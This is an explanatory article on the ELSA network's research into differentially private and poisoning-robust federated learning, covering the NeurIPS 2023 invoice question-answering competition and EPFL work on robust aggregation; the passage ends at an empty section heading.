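# ELSA's research on privacy and robustness in collaborative machine learning

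## What ELSA set out to do, and the guarantees it chose

The European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI (ELSA) was a research network that ran from September 2022 to August 2026. One of its three "grand challenges" was training a model on data held by many parties, such as hospitals, companies or the owners of household robots, when the data are too sensitive to pool and some parties may try to sabotage the result. For privacy, ELSA chose differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much any one person's data can change an algorithm's output. Against sabotage, it chose Byzantine robustness, the ability to learn correctly even when a limited fraction of the participants behave arbitrarily.

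### The network and its plan

The European Union funded ELSA through its Horizon Europe research programme, under grant 101070617, and the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Saarbrücken coordinated it. The network grew out of ELLIS, an older association of European machine-learning researchers. According to ELLIS's *10 million euros of funding for the development of the virtual center* (2022), 26 universities, institutes and companies founded ELSA, with about €7.5 million from the EU and €2.5 million from the United Kingdom and Switzerland.

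The project was due to end in August 2025. Its members had already argued for at least one more year in *Periodic Reporting for period 1*, a report on CORDIS (the EU's database of research projects) that covers the time up to February 2024. The European Commission granted the extra year in June 2025, according to Engel (2025) in *European research network of excellence "ELSA" extended until August 2026*. The last general assembly was scheduled for 5 to 7 May 2026 in Saarbrücken, according to ELLIS's notice *Final ELSA General Assembly*.

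No final report seems to be public yet, and no project has clearly taken over the work on private joint training. Angelov's April 2026 slides, *ELSA*, list four follow-ups: a project called ELLIOT, a second EU bid under review, a proposal named ELLE in negotiation with the EU's Marie Curie programme, and a German application in preparation. ELLIOT covers a different subject, with €25 million and four years to build open multimodal foundation models, according to CISPA's *ELLIOT* (2025). The slides do not describe any of the other three as a privacy project.

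ELSA set out its plan for the privacy work in "Robust Private Collaborative Learning", a chapter of its strategic research agenda, *Facing the Grand Challenges of Secure and Safe AI* (August 2023). ELSA (2023) credits Antti Honkela of the University of Helsinki as lead author of the report behind the chapter in the agenda's entry on the repository Zenodo. The nine contributors include Mario Fritz of CISPA, who coordinated the whole network, and, from partner groups, Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi (University of Milan), Martin Jaggi (EPFL, Lausanne), Catuscia Palamidessi (Inria, France) and Massimiliano Pontil (Italian Institute of Technology).

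### A round of federated learning, and where it leaks

The usual way to train on scattered data is federated learning, in which each party, or client, keeps its data and sends only model updates to a server. One round goes like this:

1. The server sends the current model, a long list of numbers called weights, to the clients or to a random sample of them.
2. Each client trains the model for a few steps on its own data, which shifts the weights a little.
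3. Each client sends back the shift. This is its update.
4. The server averages the updates, usually giving more weight to clients with more data, and adds the average to the model.

Training repeats this for many rounds, often hundreds. A single organiser runs the process, and everyone ends up with the same model. ELSA preferred the broader term collaborative learning, which covers joint training among more equal parties who may have different goals and want different models.

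The client never sends its raw data, but the updates it sends are computed from those data and sometimes reveal them. In a language model, the input weights for a particular word typically change only if the client's text contains that word, so the server can learn which words the text contains by checking which weights changed. In a simple network layer trained on a single example, the update is a multiple of the input, so the server can recover the input exactly with a little arithmetic. Averaging over many examples obscures this information but does not reliably remove it.

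The finished model can also leak information about its training data, even to someone who never saw an update. Models tend to fit the examples they trained on better than new ones. Membership inference attacks use this difference to try to tell whether given data were in the training set, for instance by checking whether the model's confidence on them is unusually high. If the model trained only on patients with a certain disease, correctly identifying someone's record as training data reveals that they have the disease.

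Clients can also attack the model. Poisoning means corrupting it by contributing false data or false updates. A Byzantine client may do anything, including sending arbitrary numbers or ignoring the protocol, whether out of malice or because its machine is broken. The Byzantine assumption is harsher than the poisoning one because it sets no limit on how far a bad contribution can be from an honest one, so a defence that holds under it also covers milder attacks by the same number of clients.

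### What differential privacy promises

Defences against attacks of this kind often fail against newer ones. ELSA wanted to avoid this cycle by first specifying what an attacker can do and then proving that no attacker within those limits succeeds. It conceded that such a proof is useful only to the extent that its assumptions about the attacker are realistic.

Differential privacy (DP) asks for very few such assumptions. Let M be a randomised algorithm, such as a training procedure that adds noise, and let D and D′ be any two datasets that differ in one protected unit, for now one person. M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every set S of possible outputs,

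P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The definition requires any output of the algorithm to be almost as likely without your data as with it. The factor e^ε sets how close the two probabilities must be, and δ is a small allowance for failure. An algorithm that published each person's record with probability δ would still satisfy the definition, so δ has to be well below one divided by the number of people.

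The factor grows exponentially with ε, from about 2.7 at ε = 1 to about 2,981 at ε = 8. Suppose an attacker uses the model to guess whether a certain patient was in the training data, and wrongly says yes 1% of the time when the patient was absent. Leaving δ aside, at ε = 1 the attacker can correctly say yes at most about 2.7% of the time when the patient was present. At ε = 8, that limit rises above 99.9%. In the worst case, then, ε = 8 guarantees almost no protection, though real attacks tend to fall well short of the limit. Partly for this reason, ELSA wanted attacks as well as proofs, since a proof gives an upper bound on what can leak and a successful attack gives a lower bound.

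The guarantee also has to be proved, because it covers every possible pair of neighbouring datasets and nobody can test them all. Tests can still catch programming errors that break it.

The noise that protects privacy also reduces accuracy, so every private method can be adjusted to give more of one and less of the other. This makes two methods hard to compare unless either privacy or accuracy is held fixed. ELSA favoured fixing the privacy level and comparing accuracy, reasoning that the law treats privacy as a hard constraint.

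### Whose data count as one unit

The inequality does not specify what D and D′ differ in. In a medical study the protected unit is plainly a patient, but it is much less obvious for business documents such as invoices, and ELSA used its document use case to show why. Protecting a single document is probably too weak. A company that issues invoices, the provider, puts its name, address and bank details on every one, so hiding the presence of any one invoice does little to hide the provider. The guarantee for a provider weakens with each of its documents in the data, so an ε of 1 per document amounts to an ε of 8 for a provider with eight invoices, and δ grows as well.

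The guarantee could instead protect the whole provider. The noise would then have to be large enough to hide the removal of a provider with thousands of invoices, which may obscure what the model was supposed to learn. In 2023 ELSA left this question open and called for new formulations closer to what applications need, but its later invoice competition had to choose one.

### Whom the participants must trust

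Systems with the same ε can differ in who adds the noise and who sees the data before the noise is added.

With a trusted curator, everyone hands raw data to one party, which trains the model and adds noise once. This gives the best accuracy, but the participants have to trust the curator completely, including its ability to keep intruders out.

With local DP, clients don't have to trust anyone else, because each adds enough noise to hide its own contribution before sending it. If 10,000 clients each add independent noise of a given size, some of it cancels in the sum, but the total is still 100 times (the square root of 10,000) what a curator would have added. ELSA judged the resulting utility poor.

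Secure aggregation lies in between. It uses cryptography to reveal only the sum of the clients' updates to the server, for example by having clients add random masks that cancel in the sum. (A 2023 secure-aggregation protocol also called ELSA is unrelated to the network.) Each of the 10,000 clients can then add a hundredth of the noise, and the total noise is the same as the curator's. Clients no longer have to trust the server with their individual updates, but they do have to trust the cryptography, and that enough other clients add their share of noise and don't pass what they know to the server. Without noise, secure aggregation still hides who contributed what, but the sum and the finished model can leak private information.

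The cryptography works on whole numbers within a fixed range, so clients must round both updates and noise, and the privacy proof must account for the rounding. ELSA's open problems included finding algorithms that come close to the curator's accuracy under these limits.

### Three research challenges

The agenda groups the research under three headings. The first is robust learning with heterogeneous data, meaning data whose distribution differs from client to client. ELSA considered Byzantine robustness relatively easy as long as all clients draw from the same distribution, want the same model and do not care about privacy. It gets harder as each condition fails. For example, a hospital with unusual patients sends an unusual update, which can look just like an attack to the server. Secure aggregation hides individual updates from the server, so many robust aggregation rules do not work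 with it.

The same heading covers online learning, where data arrive as a stream. Each participant predicts the next item, finds out how wrong it was and passes what it learned to its neighbours in a network, without a central server. The measure of performance is regret, the learner's total loss minus that of the best fixed model in hindsight. That model can be the best one for all participants together or the best one for each participant's own stream. ELSA wanted to know how much a given level of privacy increases regret, including when participants choose different levels.

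The heading on privacy, utility and incentives covers the DP algorithms already described and some alternatives. One is metric DP, which requires similar values to be nearly indistinguishable but relaxes that requirement as the values get further apart. Others use randomness already present in training, such as the random choice of examples, or shrink the model by pruning and rounding its weights. ELSA thought these might reduce leakage with less loss of accuracy, perhaps in combination with DP, though on their own they do not automatically come with a proof of privacy.

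Data owners can withdraw, so ELSA proposed to study incentives for them to take part, in the form of payments that compensate them for their loss of privacy. It also proposed to treat the arrangement as a market in which owners sell data to model builders. A fair price depends on how much each owner's data improve the model. The Shapley value, a tool from game theory, measures this by averaging an owner's marginal contribution over all the orders in which the owners could have joined. Measuring individual contributions is hard to reconcile with the rest of the programme, because secure aggregation hides them and DP deliberately limits how much any of them can influence the model.

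The remaining challenge is communication, because sending updates between machines usually takes far longer than computing them. Researchers had already found many ways to send less data, and ELSA was interested in combining these methods with privacy, robustness and models that suit each participant.

### Three use cases

ELLIS Freiburg's *What is ELSA?* lists an academic and an industrial lead for each use case. The European Molecular Biology Laboratory and NVIDIA led the health use case, which concerned genomic and clinical data. Researchers who reuse patient data typically work inside a secure computing environment that only anonymous results may leave. Large studies need data from many such environments, and moving it all into one increases the risk and the legal obstacles.

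The robotics work, led by KTH in Stockholm and the company PAL Robotics, concerned robots that learn in private homes from cameras and other sensors. These robots would do better by learning from one another's experience, but a malicious participant could teach all of them something dangerous. Noise added for privacy can also make a robot's movements less accurate and so less safe. ELSA concluded from this that one cannot simply run a private method alongside a robust one.

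The Computer Vision Center near Barcelona and Yooz, a company that automates invoice processing, led ELSA's work on document intelligence. The task was to answer questions about the image of a document, such as what the total on an invoice is. One company may have too few documents to train a good model, and pooling them with other companies' documents could show competitors whom it does business with.

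### What changed after 2023

By February 2024 the group had added privacy with foundation models and the generation of private synthetic data to its plan. According to CORDIS, it did so because of changes in the wider research environment. Foundation models are large models, already trained on broad data, that others then adapt. Synthetic data are artificial records that resemble a real dataset.

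ELSA's agenda had already listed both among its further directions. There, ELSA noted that fine-tuning an existing model on sensitive data gives much better accuracy under DP than training from scratch. It also warned that the existing model's training data might already include the test data, which would make a private method look better than it is. ELSA was more guarded about synthetic data, because good records are hard to produce under strong DP and analysing them as if they were real can bias the results.

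## Training a shared model under differential privacy: the invoice competition

ELSA tested private joint training in a public competition at NeurIPS 2023, one of the main machine-learning conferences. The organisers, from the University of Helsinki, the Computer Vision Center, CISPA, Inria and Yooz, divided a set of invoices among ten simulated clients and asked participants to train one shared model. One track rewarded sending little data between clients and server, and the other rewarded accuracy under differential privacy, with the invoice provider as the protected unit. *Privacy-Aware Document Visual Question Answering* (Tito, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) describes the dataset and the organisers' own experiments. *NeurIPS 2023 Competition* (Tobaben, Souibgui and colleagues, 2024), written with the best teams, analyses the results. Both papers acknowledge ELSA's grant.

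### Questions about invoices

The model receives an image of an invoice page, the words and their positions as detected by text-recognition software, and a question, such as which company issued the invoice. It then writes the answer.

The invoices come from public archives, so the competition exposed no real secrets. An Amazon tool extracted facts such as names and amounts, and people checked them. The facts were then turned into questions using templates reworded by a language model. The dataset has 336,842 question-answer pairs on 37,669 documents from 6,574 providers. The ten clients hold 221,319 of these pairs for training. Another 74,082 are for validation and testing, and the organisers set the rest aside for attacks on the trained models.

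Each client has between 400 and 429 providers, none shared with another client. The average provider has six training documents, but one has 2,283, half of its client's documents. The validation and test sets include both providers from the training data and new ones.

The main score is ANLS (average normalised Levenshtein similarity), which gives partial credit for near misses. For each question, it counts the single-character edits needed to turn the model's answer into the correct answer, divides by the length of the longer answer, and subtracts the result from 1. Misreading "1,250.00" as "1,260.00" is an error of one edit in eight characters, so it scores 0.875.

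All participants had to start from the same model, Visual T5, which combines a language model trained on web text with an image encoder. The organisers had already trained it to answer questions about other kinds of documents. It scores 0.4458 with no invoice training. Training it on all the invoices in one place, without privacy protection, raises the score to 0.9091.

### The communication track

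The organisers' baseline for this track was ordinary federated learning with two clients per round. It froze the image encoder and trained the other 250 million or so parameters. Each message was 1.12 GB, and ten rounds sent 44.65 GB in total. The resulting model scored 0.8873 on the test set. To qualify, an entry had to reach 0.8242 on the validation set, 5% below the baseline's 0.8676. The qualifying entry that sent the least data won.

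Aashiq Muhamed, Kevin Kuo and Virginia Smith of Carnegie Mellon University won with LoRA (low-rank adaptation). LoRA leaves an existing weight matrix W unchanged and learns a correction BA, the product of two thin matrices. In this model W is 768 × 768, with 589,824 entries. The team used rank 6, so B is 768 × 6, A is 6 × 768, and the correction has 9,216 numbers to train. They corrected two matrices in each of 36 attention layers, which took about 660,000 parameters. They also trained 2.75 million parameters directly, in the parts that handle word positions and connect the image encoder to the language model. The total of 3.4 million is 1.4% of the number the baseline trained.

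With LoRA, each message shrinks to 13.7 MB at four bytes per parameter. LoRA needed seven rounds to reach the threshold, compared with four for full training. Total communication was therefore 13.7 MB × 2 clients × 7 rounds × 2 directions = 384 MB, which matches the reported 0.38 GB. The test score was 0.8566.

The team then improved on its official entry. Using one client per round and making 16 passes over that client's data instead of one, they needed only two rounds and 55 MB of communication, and the score rose to 0.8683. Finally, they quantized the parameters, rounding each to one of 16 values just before sending it, with a shared scale for every 64 parameters. This takes 4.5 bits per parameter instead of 32 and cuts the total to 7.7 MB, with a score of 0.8673.

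The runners-up, from NTT and the Institute of Science Tokyo, cut each message by about 26% by freezing the embedding layer, which turns words into lists of numbers. Their main change was to the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. With their optimiser, FedShampoo, the model scored 0.8891 after three rounds with 10.01 GB, the best score without privacy in the competition.

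The qualifying threshold was too low to test collaboration. Muhamed and colleagues also trained on single clients, and all four they tried reached validation scores between 0.831 and 0.835 after 16 passes. A single quantized 1.9 MB upload from one client, not averaged with any other, scored 0.8301. Single clients probably did this well because the questions about each client's invoices are of the same kinds. Collaboration added a few points above the threshold, which earned no credit under the rules.

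Using one client per round also works against privacy. Secure aggregation hides an update among others, and here there are no others.

### One private round, step by step

The baseline for the privacy track treats each provider as a small client inside the real one. A round goes like this:

1. The server picks clients at random, two of the ten on average, and sends them the model.
2. Each of these clients picks 50 of its providers at random.
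3. For each provider, the client trains a fresh copy of the model on that provider's invoices alone. The change in the weights is the provider's update.
4. The client clips each update. If the update, taken as a vector, is longer than 0.5, the client scales it down to 0.5.
5. The client adds up the clipped updates and adds Gaussian noise (random numbers from a bell curve) to every parameter.
6. The server averages what the clients send and adds the result to the model.

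Because of steps 3 and 4, a provider can change the sum by at most 0.5, whether it has one invoice or 2,283. The noise only has to hide a change of that size.

Each client adds only its share of the noise, so Tito and colleagues rely on secure aggregation to hide the individual messages. They assume an attacker who sees every version of the shared model but follows the protocol, so the competition did not cover malicious clients. If the random draw picks no clients, the server still has to add noise.

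### Adding up the privacy loss

Every round reveals a little more, and the accounting has to cover all of them. It starts from the chance q that a given provider takes part in a round:

q = C · M / (providers at the smallest client) = 0.2 × 50 / 400 = 0.025.

C is the chance that the server picks the provider's client, and M is the number of providers that client then draws. The calculation uses the smallest client because its providers have the highest chance of being drawn.

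A provider that usually sits out a round is harder to detect. The proof measures this with Rényi differential privacy, which compares the model's possible outputs with and without the provider. Its order, α, sets how much weight rare but revealing outputs get. The convenience of this measure is that losses from successive rounds simply add up. If one round costs ξ(α), which depends on q and the noise, then T rounds satisfy (ε, δ)-differential privacy with

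ε = min over α of [ T · ξ(α) + log((α − 1)/α) − (log δ + log α)/(α − 1) ].

If the noise on each parameter has a standard deviation equal to the clipping norm and δ is the competition's value of 10⁻⁵, the formula gives an ε of about 1.4 for the baseline's five rounds. With every provider taking part in every round, ε would be about 12. Increasing the number of rounds to 30 at the baseline's sampling rate raises ε only to about 1.7. In practice, the organisers' script starts with the target ε and calculates the noise needed to meet it.

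### Results of the privacy track

Ragul N and Rintu Kutum of Ashoka University in India won at all three privacy levels. The table compares their test scores with the other private results on the same data.

| Training method | ε = 1 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition baseline | 0.4832 | 0.5024 | 0.5132 |
| Runner-up (NTT) | 0.5724 | 0.6018 | 0.6033 |
| Winner (LoRA, 30 rounds) | 0.5854 | 0.6121 | 0.6225 |
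| Tito and colleagues, federated | 0.5747 | 0.6191 | 0.6581 |
| Tito and colleagues, pooled data | 0.6152 | 0.6692 | 0.6719 |

The baseline at ε = 1 scores barely above 0.4458, the score of a model not trained on these invoices. At ε = 8, which is a weak worst-case guarantee, the winner gets about 40% of the way from 0.4458 to 0.8891, the best score without privacy.

The winners used LoRA and trained for 30 rounds instead of five, which LoRA's small messages made practical. Both changes plausibly helped. Noise is added to every trained parameter, so the length of the whole noise vector grows with the square root of the number of parameters, while clipping limits an update to the same length however many parameters it has. Training 3.4 million parameters, as the winners of the other track did, instead of 250 million would make the noise vector about 8.6 times shorter. The accounting formula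 shows that the extra rounds weaken privacy only slightly.

The competition results don't show how much each change contributed, though, and LoRA may not have been essential. In their own federated run, Tito and colleagues trained all the parameters and still beat the winner at ε = 4 and 8. They used every provider of each sampled client, about 830 per round instead of 100, which spreads the noise over many more updates. They also ran ten rounds, and at those two privacy levels their clipping norm was ten times larger.

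After the deadline, the runners-up found another weakness in the baseline. Its optimiser, AdamW, often produced long updates, and clipping them discarded useful information. Replacing AdamW with a simpler momentum-based method raised the runners-up's own score at ε = 1 to 0.5918, apparently on validation data. So part of the winners' lead over the baseline is due to the baseline's poor tuning.

The pooled results show that protecting providers causes most of the loss in accuracy. At ε = 8, this protection lowers accuracy by 0.24 even when one trusted party holds all the data, while keeping the data scattered lowers it by only 0.014 for Tito and colleagues. A better federated method can recover the 0.014, but the 0.24 comes from training the model on invoices while hiding any single company's influence on it, in a dataset with only 4,149 training providers.

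### How the organisers checked the privacy claims

Teams in this track had to submit a privacy proof and their code. Several organisers separately reviewed each method, proof and program. They concentrated on clipping, adding noise and privacy accounting, where a small mistake can void the guarantee. They read the code but did not rerun it or write tests. Tobaben and colleagues considered this sufficient for the few entries they had, but noted that it would not scale to a large competition.

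Most teams adapted the organisers' proof, which made the reviews quick but means that any flaw in it carries over to theirs. One step looks doubtful because the theorem behind the accounting assumes that each provider is drawn independently, whereas the baseline draws clients first, so a client's providers are either all eligible or all excluded. Differential privacy has to hold in the worst case, where an attacker can tell from the sum that a certain client took part. A provider at that client then has a 50/400 = 0.125 chance of being included, not 0.025. In the example above, allowing for this raises ε for five rounds from about 1.4 to about 2.6. The same objection applies to the federated run by Tito and colleagues.

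The stated ε also leaves out any leakage from tuning or from the data behind the starting model. Teams typically try many settings before the final run, and each trial on private data can leak something, but the accounting covers only the rounds of a single run. The organisers assumed that the data behind the starting model was public and harmless, but text from the web can contain personal information that its subjects never meant to publish. Language models can also be pre-trained under differential privacy. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026), an outside paper, uses VaultGemma as an example.

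ELSA had wanted attacks as well as proofs, but the organisers ran no attacks on the competition entries, so there is no measure of how much the winning models actually leak. Researchers have attacked other models trained on these invoices, and ELSA later built a second competition around those attacks.

### Later work on clipping and LoRA

By the end of May 2024, the communication track had 13 submissions and the privacy track had six. The benchmark stayed open, but no later results on the privacy track seem to have been published. Research elsewhere has since clarified two of the choices that mattered in that track.

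The first is the clipping norm. If it is too small, clipping distorts the updates, and if it is too large, the added noise overwhelms them. Searching for a good value uses up some of the privacy budget. In *DP-LAC*, Mehmood, Xu and colleagues (2026), working at Samsung and outside ELSA, accounted for this by giving each method that needs tuning only a third of the total ε. Their method sets the first norm from a private poll of the clients, then shrinks it as the model's error on public data falls. With 1,000 clients, each protected as a whole, they fine-tuned a language model with about a billion parameters to classify sentences as positive or negative. At ε = 2 it was right 67.7% of the time, against 57.9% with a fixed norm and 50% for guessing. At ε = 8 the gap narrowed to 86.4% against 83.0%. The method needs public data similar to the private data, which an invoice company might not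 have.

The second is LoRA. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LoRA for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning in Large Models*, also outside ELSA, found that it can make noise worse. Adding noise to both thin matrices gives

(B + N_B)(A + N_A) = BA + B·N_A + N_B·A + N_B·N_A,

and the last term multiplies noise by noise. When the noise is strong enough, this disturbs the model more than noise on all of its original weights would. Their remedy is to train A and B in alternate steps, so that the last term never arises within a step. On an image-classification task at ε = 3, alternating alone raised accuracy from 30.6% to 53.1%.

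Their language results, including 82.4% at ε = 1 on judging whether one sentence follows from another, look far better than the competition's but are not comparable, because they protect single examples, whereas the competition protected everything a company had contributed. Their ε also holds only against outsiders. In the language experiments, their formula gives an ε ten times larger against the server. *FedMentor* (2025), another outside study, reports accuracy close to non-private training on mental-health conversations, but it does not add up the privacy loss across rounds, so its figures cannot be compared with the competition's either.

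Large general models may make some of this training unnecessary. In *Differentially Private In-Context Learning with Nearest Neighbor Search*, Koskela, Kulkarni and Zumot (2025), who worked at Nokia and were also outside ELSA, used the competition's invoices. They split the invoices most similar to the one in question into several groups, put each group into a model's prompt as worked examples, and combined the answers with noise. This beat an earlier private method that picked its examples at random. They protected one record at a time, tested 100 questions and used different metrics, so their results do not show whether the approach would beat 0.6225 when protecting whole providers. It also uses privacy budget on every question instead of once during training, and an invoice can no longer be used when its budget runs out.

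## Defending joint training against poisoned contributions

ELSA's agenda covered malicious clients, which the invoice competition left out. ELSA expected defences against them to work least well when clients hold different data and also need privacy, and researchers have quantified that difficulty. Much of this research comes from EPFL, an ELSA partner. There is no evidence that ELSA funded any of the work described here, though it may have funded other papers on the subject.

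### From the mean to the median

A single client can move an average as far as it likes. If nine clients each send a number close to 1 and a tenth sends 1,000,000, the mean is about 100,000. A client that can estimate what the others will send can choose the result. Adding honest clients doesn't help, because the bad one can send a bigger number. A real update contains millions of numbers, and a client can manipulate the average of each one this way.

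The median, the middle value after sorting, stays close to 1 whatever the tenth client sends. As long as fewer than half of the clients are bad, the median lies between the smallest and the largest honest value. Robust aggregation means replacing the average with a rule of this kind. The common ones are:

- The coordinate-wise median takes the median of each parameter separately.
- The trimmed mean drops the f largest and f smallest values of each parameter and averages the rest, where f is the number of bad clients it should withstand.
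- The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates.
- Krum picks the one update that lies closest to its nearest neighbours.
- Centred clipping averages the updates but limits how far each can pull the result away from a reference point.

### When the median leaves out honest clients

Now suppose all ten clients are honest, but six send 0 and four send 1. The mean is 0.4 and the median is 0. The four might be hospitals treating a disease the other six never see, and a model trained using the median would learn nothing from them.

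*Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020), an EPFL study funded by the Swiss National Science Foundation, shows that a defence against poisoned contributions can reduce accuracy even when every client is honest. The researchers trained a model to recognise handwritten digits on 20 honest clients whose data differed, with some digits much rarer than others. Averaging the clients' updates gave 98.8% accuracy. Using the coordinate-wise median as a defence gave only 80.4%, because the resulting model learned the most common digits and ignored the rest.

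Malicious clients can exploit the same weakness by all copying one honest client's update, which gives that client's data too much influence. A filter can't reject the copies because each is identical to a genuine update.

Karimireddy and colleagues proposed bucketing as a remedy. The server shuffles the updates, puts them into small groups, averages each group, and applies the robust rule to the averages. In the example with six 0s and four 1s, the ten clients can be paired in 945 ways. In 900 of them, or about 95%, the median of the five averages is 0.5, which is much closer to the true mean of 0.4 than the original median of 0.

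The table shows test accuracy in percent, first with no attack and then with five of the 25 clients copying an honest client. The two experiments used different data, so figures can be compared only within the same experiment.

| Rule | No attack | No attack, pairs | Copying | Copying, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 98.8 | 98.7 | 92.7 | 92.7 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 80.4 | 95.6 | 64.3 | 78.6 |
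| Geometric median | 82.6 | 97.3 | 78.9 | 91.2 |
| Krum | 89.9 | 93.3 | 37.3 | 53.2 |
| Centred clipping | 98.8 | 98.8 | 91.5 | 92.6 |

Centred clipping works well with little help, but someone has to choose its clipping limit, and the right limit depends on how much honest updates differ. Taking the mean also works well here, but only because copying is a mild attack.

Bucketing makes the honest inputs more alike but gives bad clients more influence. If ten clients are grouped into random pairs, one bad client is a tenth of the clients but spoils a fifth of the buckets. Three bad clients cannot control the median of ten inputs, but with probability two-thirds they land in three different pairs and control the median of the five buckets.

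### How many bad clients are too many

Karimireddy and colleagues proved that no algorithm can avoid a certain amount of error, because the server cannot tell an unusual hospital from an attacker. More training does not remove this error, which grows with the fraction of bad clients and with how much the honest ones differ.

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, also worked at EPFL, with money from the same Swiss foundation and an EPFL-Inria grant. They found that differences between clients also reduce the number of bad clients that any method can tolerate. Their measure of difference uses gradients, which give the direction in which a model's error rises fastest. Let g_i be the gradient on honest client i's data and g the average over all honest clients. They assume that, for every possible setting of the model,

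average of ‖g_i − g‖² ≤ G² + B²‖g‖².

G allows for disagreement that remains even when training has finished and the average gradient is zero. B is the rate at which disagreement may grow with the average gradient. If f of n clients are bad, no algorithm can guarantee a useful result unless

f/n < 1/(2 + B²).

The limit is the familiar one half at B = 0, a third at B = 1, and a sixth at B = 2.

The proof uses three groups of clients. One group of f clients pulls the model strongly toward a point z, another group of f pulls it strongly toward 0, and the rest pull it weakly toward 0. The correct model is 0 if the first group is lying, but close to z if the second group is. The server receives the same messages in both cases, so any model it chooses is wrong in one of them. B determines how weak the remaining clients' pull can be. Once the fraction of bad clients reaches the limit, z can be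 arbitrarily far from 0, so the error has no bound.

Training gets worse well before that point. For a standard class of simple models, the unavoidable error is at least proportional to

G² · f / (n − (2 + B²)f).

With ten clients and B = 1, going from two bad clients to three multiplies this by six.

In an experiment on handwritten digits, Allouah and colleagues gave each of ten honest clients examples of only one digit and added between one and nine bad clients. They averaged each update with its nearest neighbours, then applied one of four robust rules. All four rules failed once more than a quarter of the clients were bad. A quarter is the theoretical limit for B² = 2, so the result supports the theory, but it does not test the exact formula because B is hard to measure in practice.

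If a model is large enough to fit every honest client's data at once, bad updates become easier to spot, because the honest gradients all shrink to zero as training proceeds. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that training can then reach the best model despite the attackers, provided there are few enough of them for the given B.

### Two conflicts with privacy

Secure aggregation hides individual updates from the server, which needs them to compute a median. Bucketing might partly solve this, since the server could learn the sum of each bucket instead of the sum of all updates. But smaller buckets would give each update less privacy.

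Differential privacy increases the error of robust aggregation rules. That error depends on how far apart the honest updates are, and the noise added for privacy pushes them further apart. The effect is largest for large models, since their noise vectors are longer.

In the invoice competition, privacy noise could hide a false update far larger than the honest ones. If noise with a standard deviation equal to the clipping norm of 0.5 were shared between two clients, each client's noise across 250 million parameters would have a length of about 5,600. The clipped updates from the client's 50 invoice providers would add up to a length of at most 25. A malicious client could leave out the noise and send a false update of length 5,600, which would typically be no further from the honest messages than they are from one another. Training only the 3.4 million parameters of the competition's LoRA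 entry would cut the noise to about 650, still far longer than the combined honest updates.

*On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2023) studied this conflict in general. Under the trilemma, a system that adds noise for privacy and also resists bad clients has to give up accuracy. *SABLE* (Choffrut, Sirdey and colleagues, 2023) cites the result as a fundamental trade-off and proposes to avoid it by using encryption instead of noise. The *SABLE* researchers worked at EPFL and the French research institute CEA List, and the paper's main text names no funder.

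SABLE uses homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer add and multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The clients encrypt their updates, the server computes a trimmed sum from the encrypted values, and the clients decrypt the result. Deciding which values to trim is the hard part, because it requires comparing every pair of clients on every parameter. Homomorphic encryption has no built-in comparison, so SABLE has to construct one from many additions and multiplications. To keep this manageable, clients round each number to between two and four bits.

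Despite the rounding, SABLE was about as accurate as the same method without encryption, both with five bad clients out of 15 on handwritten digits and with two out of nine on small photographs. The main drawback is speed. For the photograph model, which has 712,854 parameters, one aggregation took 125 minutes on a single processor core and two minutes on 64 cores. Training took 2,000 steps, so aggregation would take almost three days on 64 cores. Using five randomly chosen clients out of the nine in each step cuts this to about 22 hours.

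If time grows in proportion to model size, one aggregation of all 250 million parameters trained in the competition's baseline would take about 12 hours on 64 cores, and one of the LoRA entry's 3.4 million parameters would take about ten minutes. Encrypted filtering may therefore be practical for an adapter that needs only a few rounds, but it is not practical for full training.

SABLE hides the updates from a curious server only if the server follows the protocol and no client gives it the decryption key. It does not protect the finished model, and adding differential privacy to do so would bring back the noise and therefore the trilemma. If clients use shared randomness to add noise that largely cancels when the server combines the updates, the model loses less accuracy than if they add noise independently.

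### Does robust aggregation defeat its own purpose?

In *On the Conflict between Robustness and Learning in Collaborative Machine Learning*, Raynal and Troncoso (2024) raise a more basic objection that applies even when privacy is not a concern. They argue that a client can reliably filter out bad updates only if it already knows so much that it has little to learn from the others. Both worked at EPFL, and they name no funder in the 2024 version. They presented the work at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2025.

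One of the two families of robust rules checks how far an update is from some reference, such as the other updates or the client's own. If such a rule could separate good from bad updates perfectly, a client could try possible updates until the rule accepted one, and so build a good model alone. If the rule is imperfect, an attacker can send harmful updates that stay just inside the permitted distance in every round. A tighter limit slows both the attacker and honest learning.

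Rules in the other family test whether an update makes the model better or worse on data that the client or server holds. This test is reliable only if those data represent everyone's data well, in which case their owner could have trained a good model alone. Otherwise, the test misses harm in the cases where the owner has the most to learn.

Raynal and Troncoso tested three distance-based rules on handwritten digits, with two malicious clients out of 20. When the clients' data differed, no rule let the honest clients learn under attack. When the data were similar, the honest clients did learn, but the model kept drifting towards the attackers' target. In a diabetes task with two malicious clients out of ten, the models predicted "no diabetes" for every patient, yet their final error rate of 32% matched the best result in an earlier study.

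They also tested two rules of the other family, this time with only honest clients. They counted an update as harmful if it made the model worse on the whole dataset. A client with a tenth of the training data accepted about a third of the harmful updates.

These results are a warning against relying on default settings, but the general claim is weaker than it sounds. It sets the standard at perfect detection, which the theory of robust aggregation does not promise. The guarantee that Karimireddy and colleagues give is that the result will be close to the honest average, even if some bad updates get through:

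expected squared error ≤ c · δ · ρ²,

where c is a constant, δ is the fraction of bad clients and ρ² limits the expected squared distance between honest updates. If honest clients are similar, an undetected bad update can do little damage. Honest clients also push back in every round, so small manipulations do not simply add up. The convergence proofs from EPFL take this into account.

The step from a perfect filter to a good model is also unrealistic because it ignores computing time, and searching through all possible updates of a model with millions of parameters is infeasible. A hospital may have enough patients to notice that a model is bad but too few to train a good one. The experiments did not test bucketing or the nearest-neighbour step, which were both designed for clients with different data.

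The rest of the objection is still serious, because clients have the most to gain from collaboration when their data differ, which is also when ρ² is large and the guarantee is weak. The lower bounds from EPFL support this conclusion. Raynal and Troncoso accept that the remaining risk may be tolerable in advertising, but not in health care, one of ELSA's use cases.

### What happens with only a few hospitals

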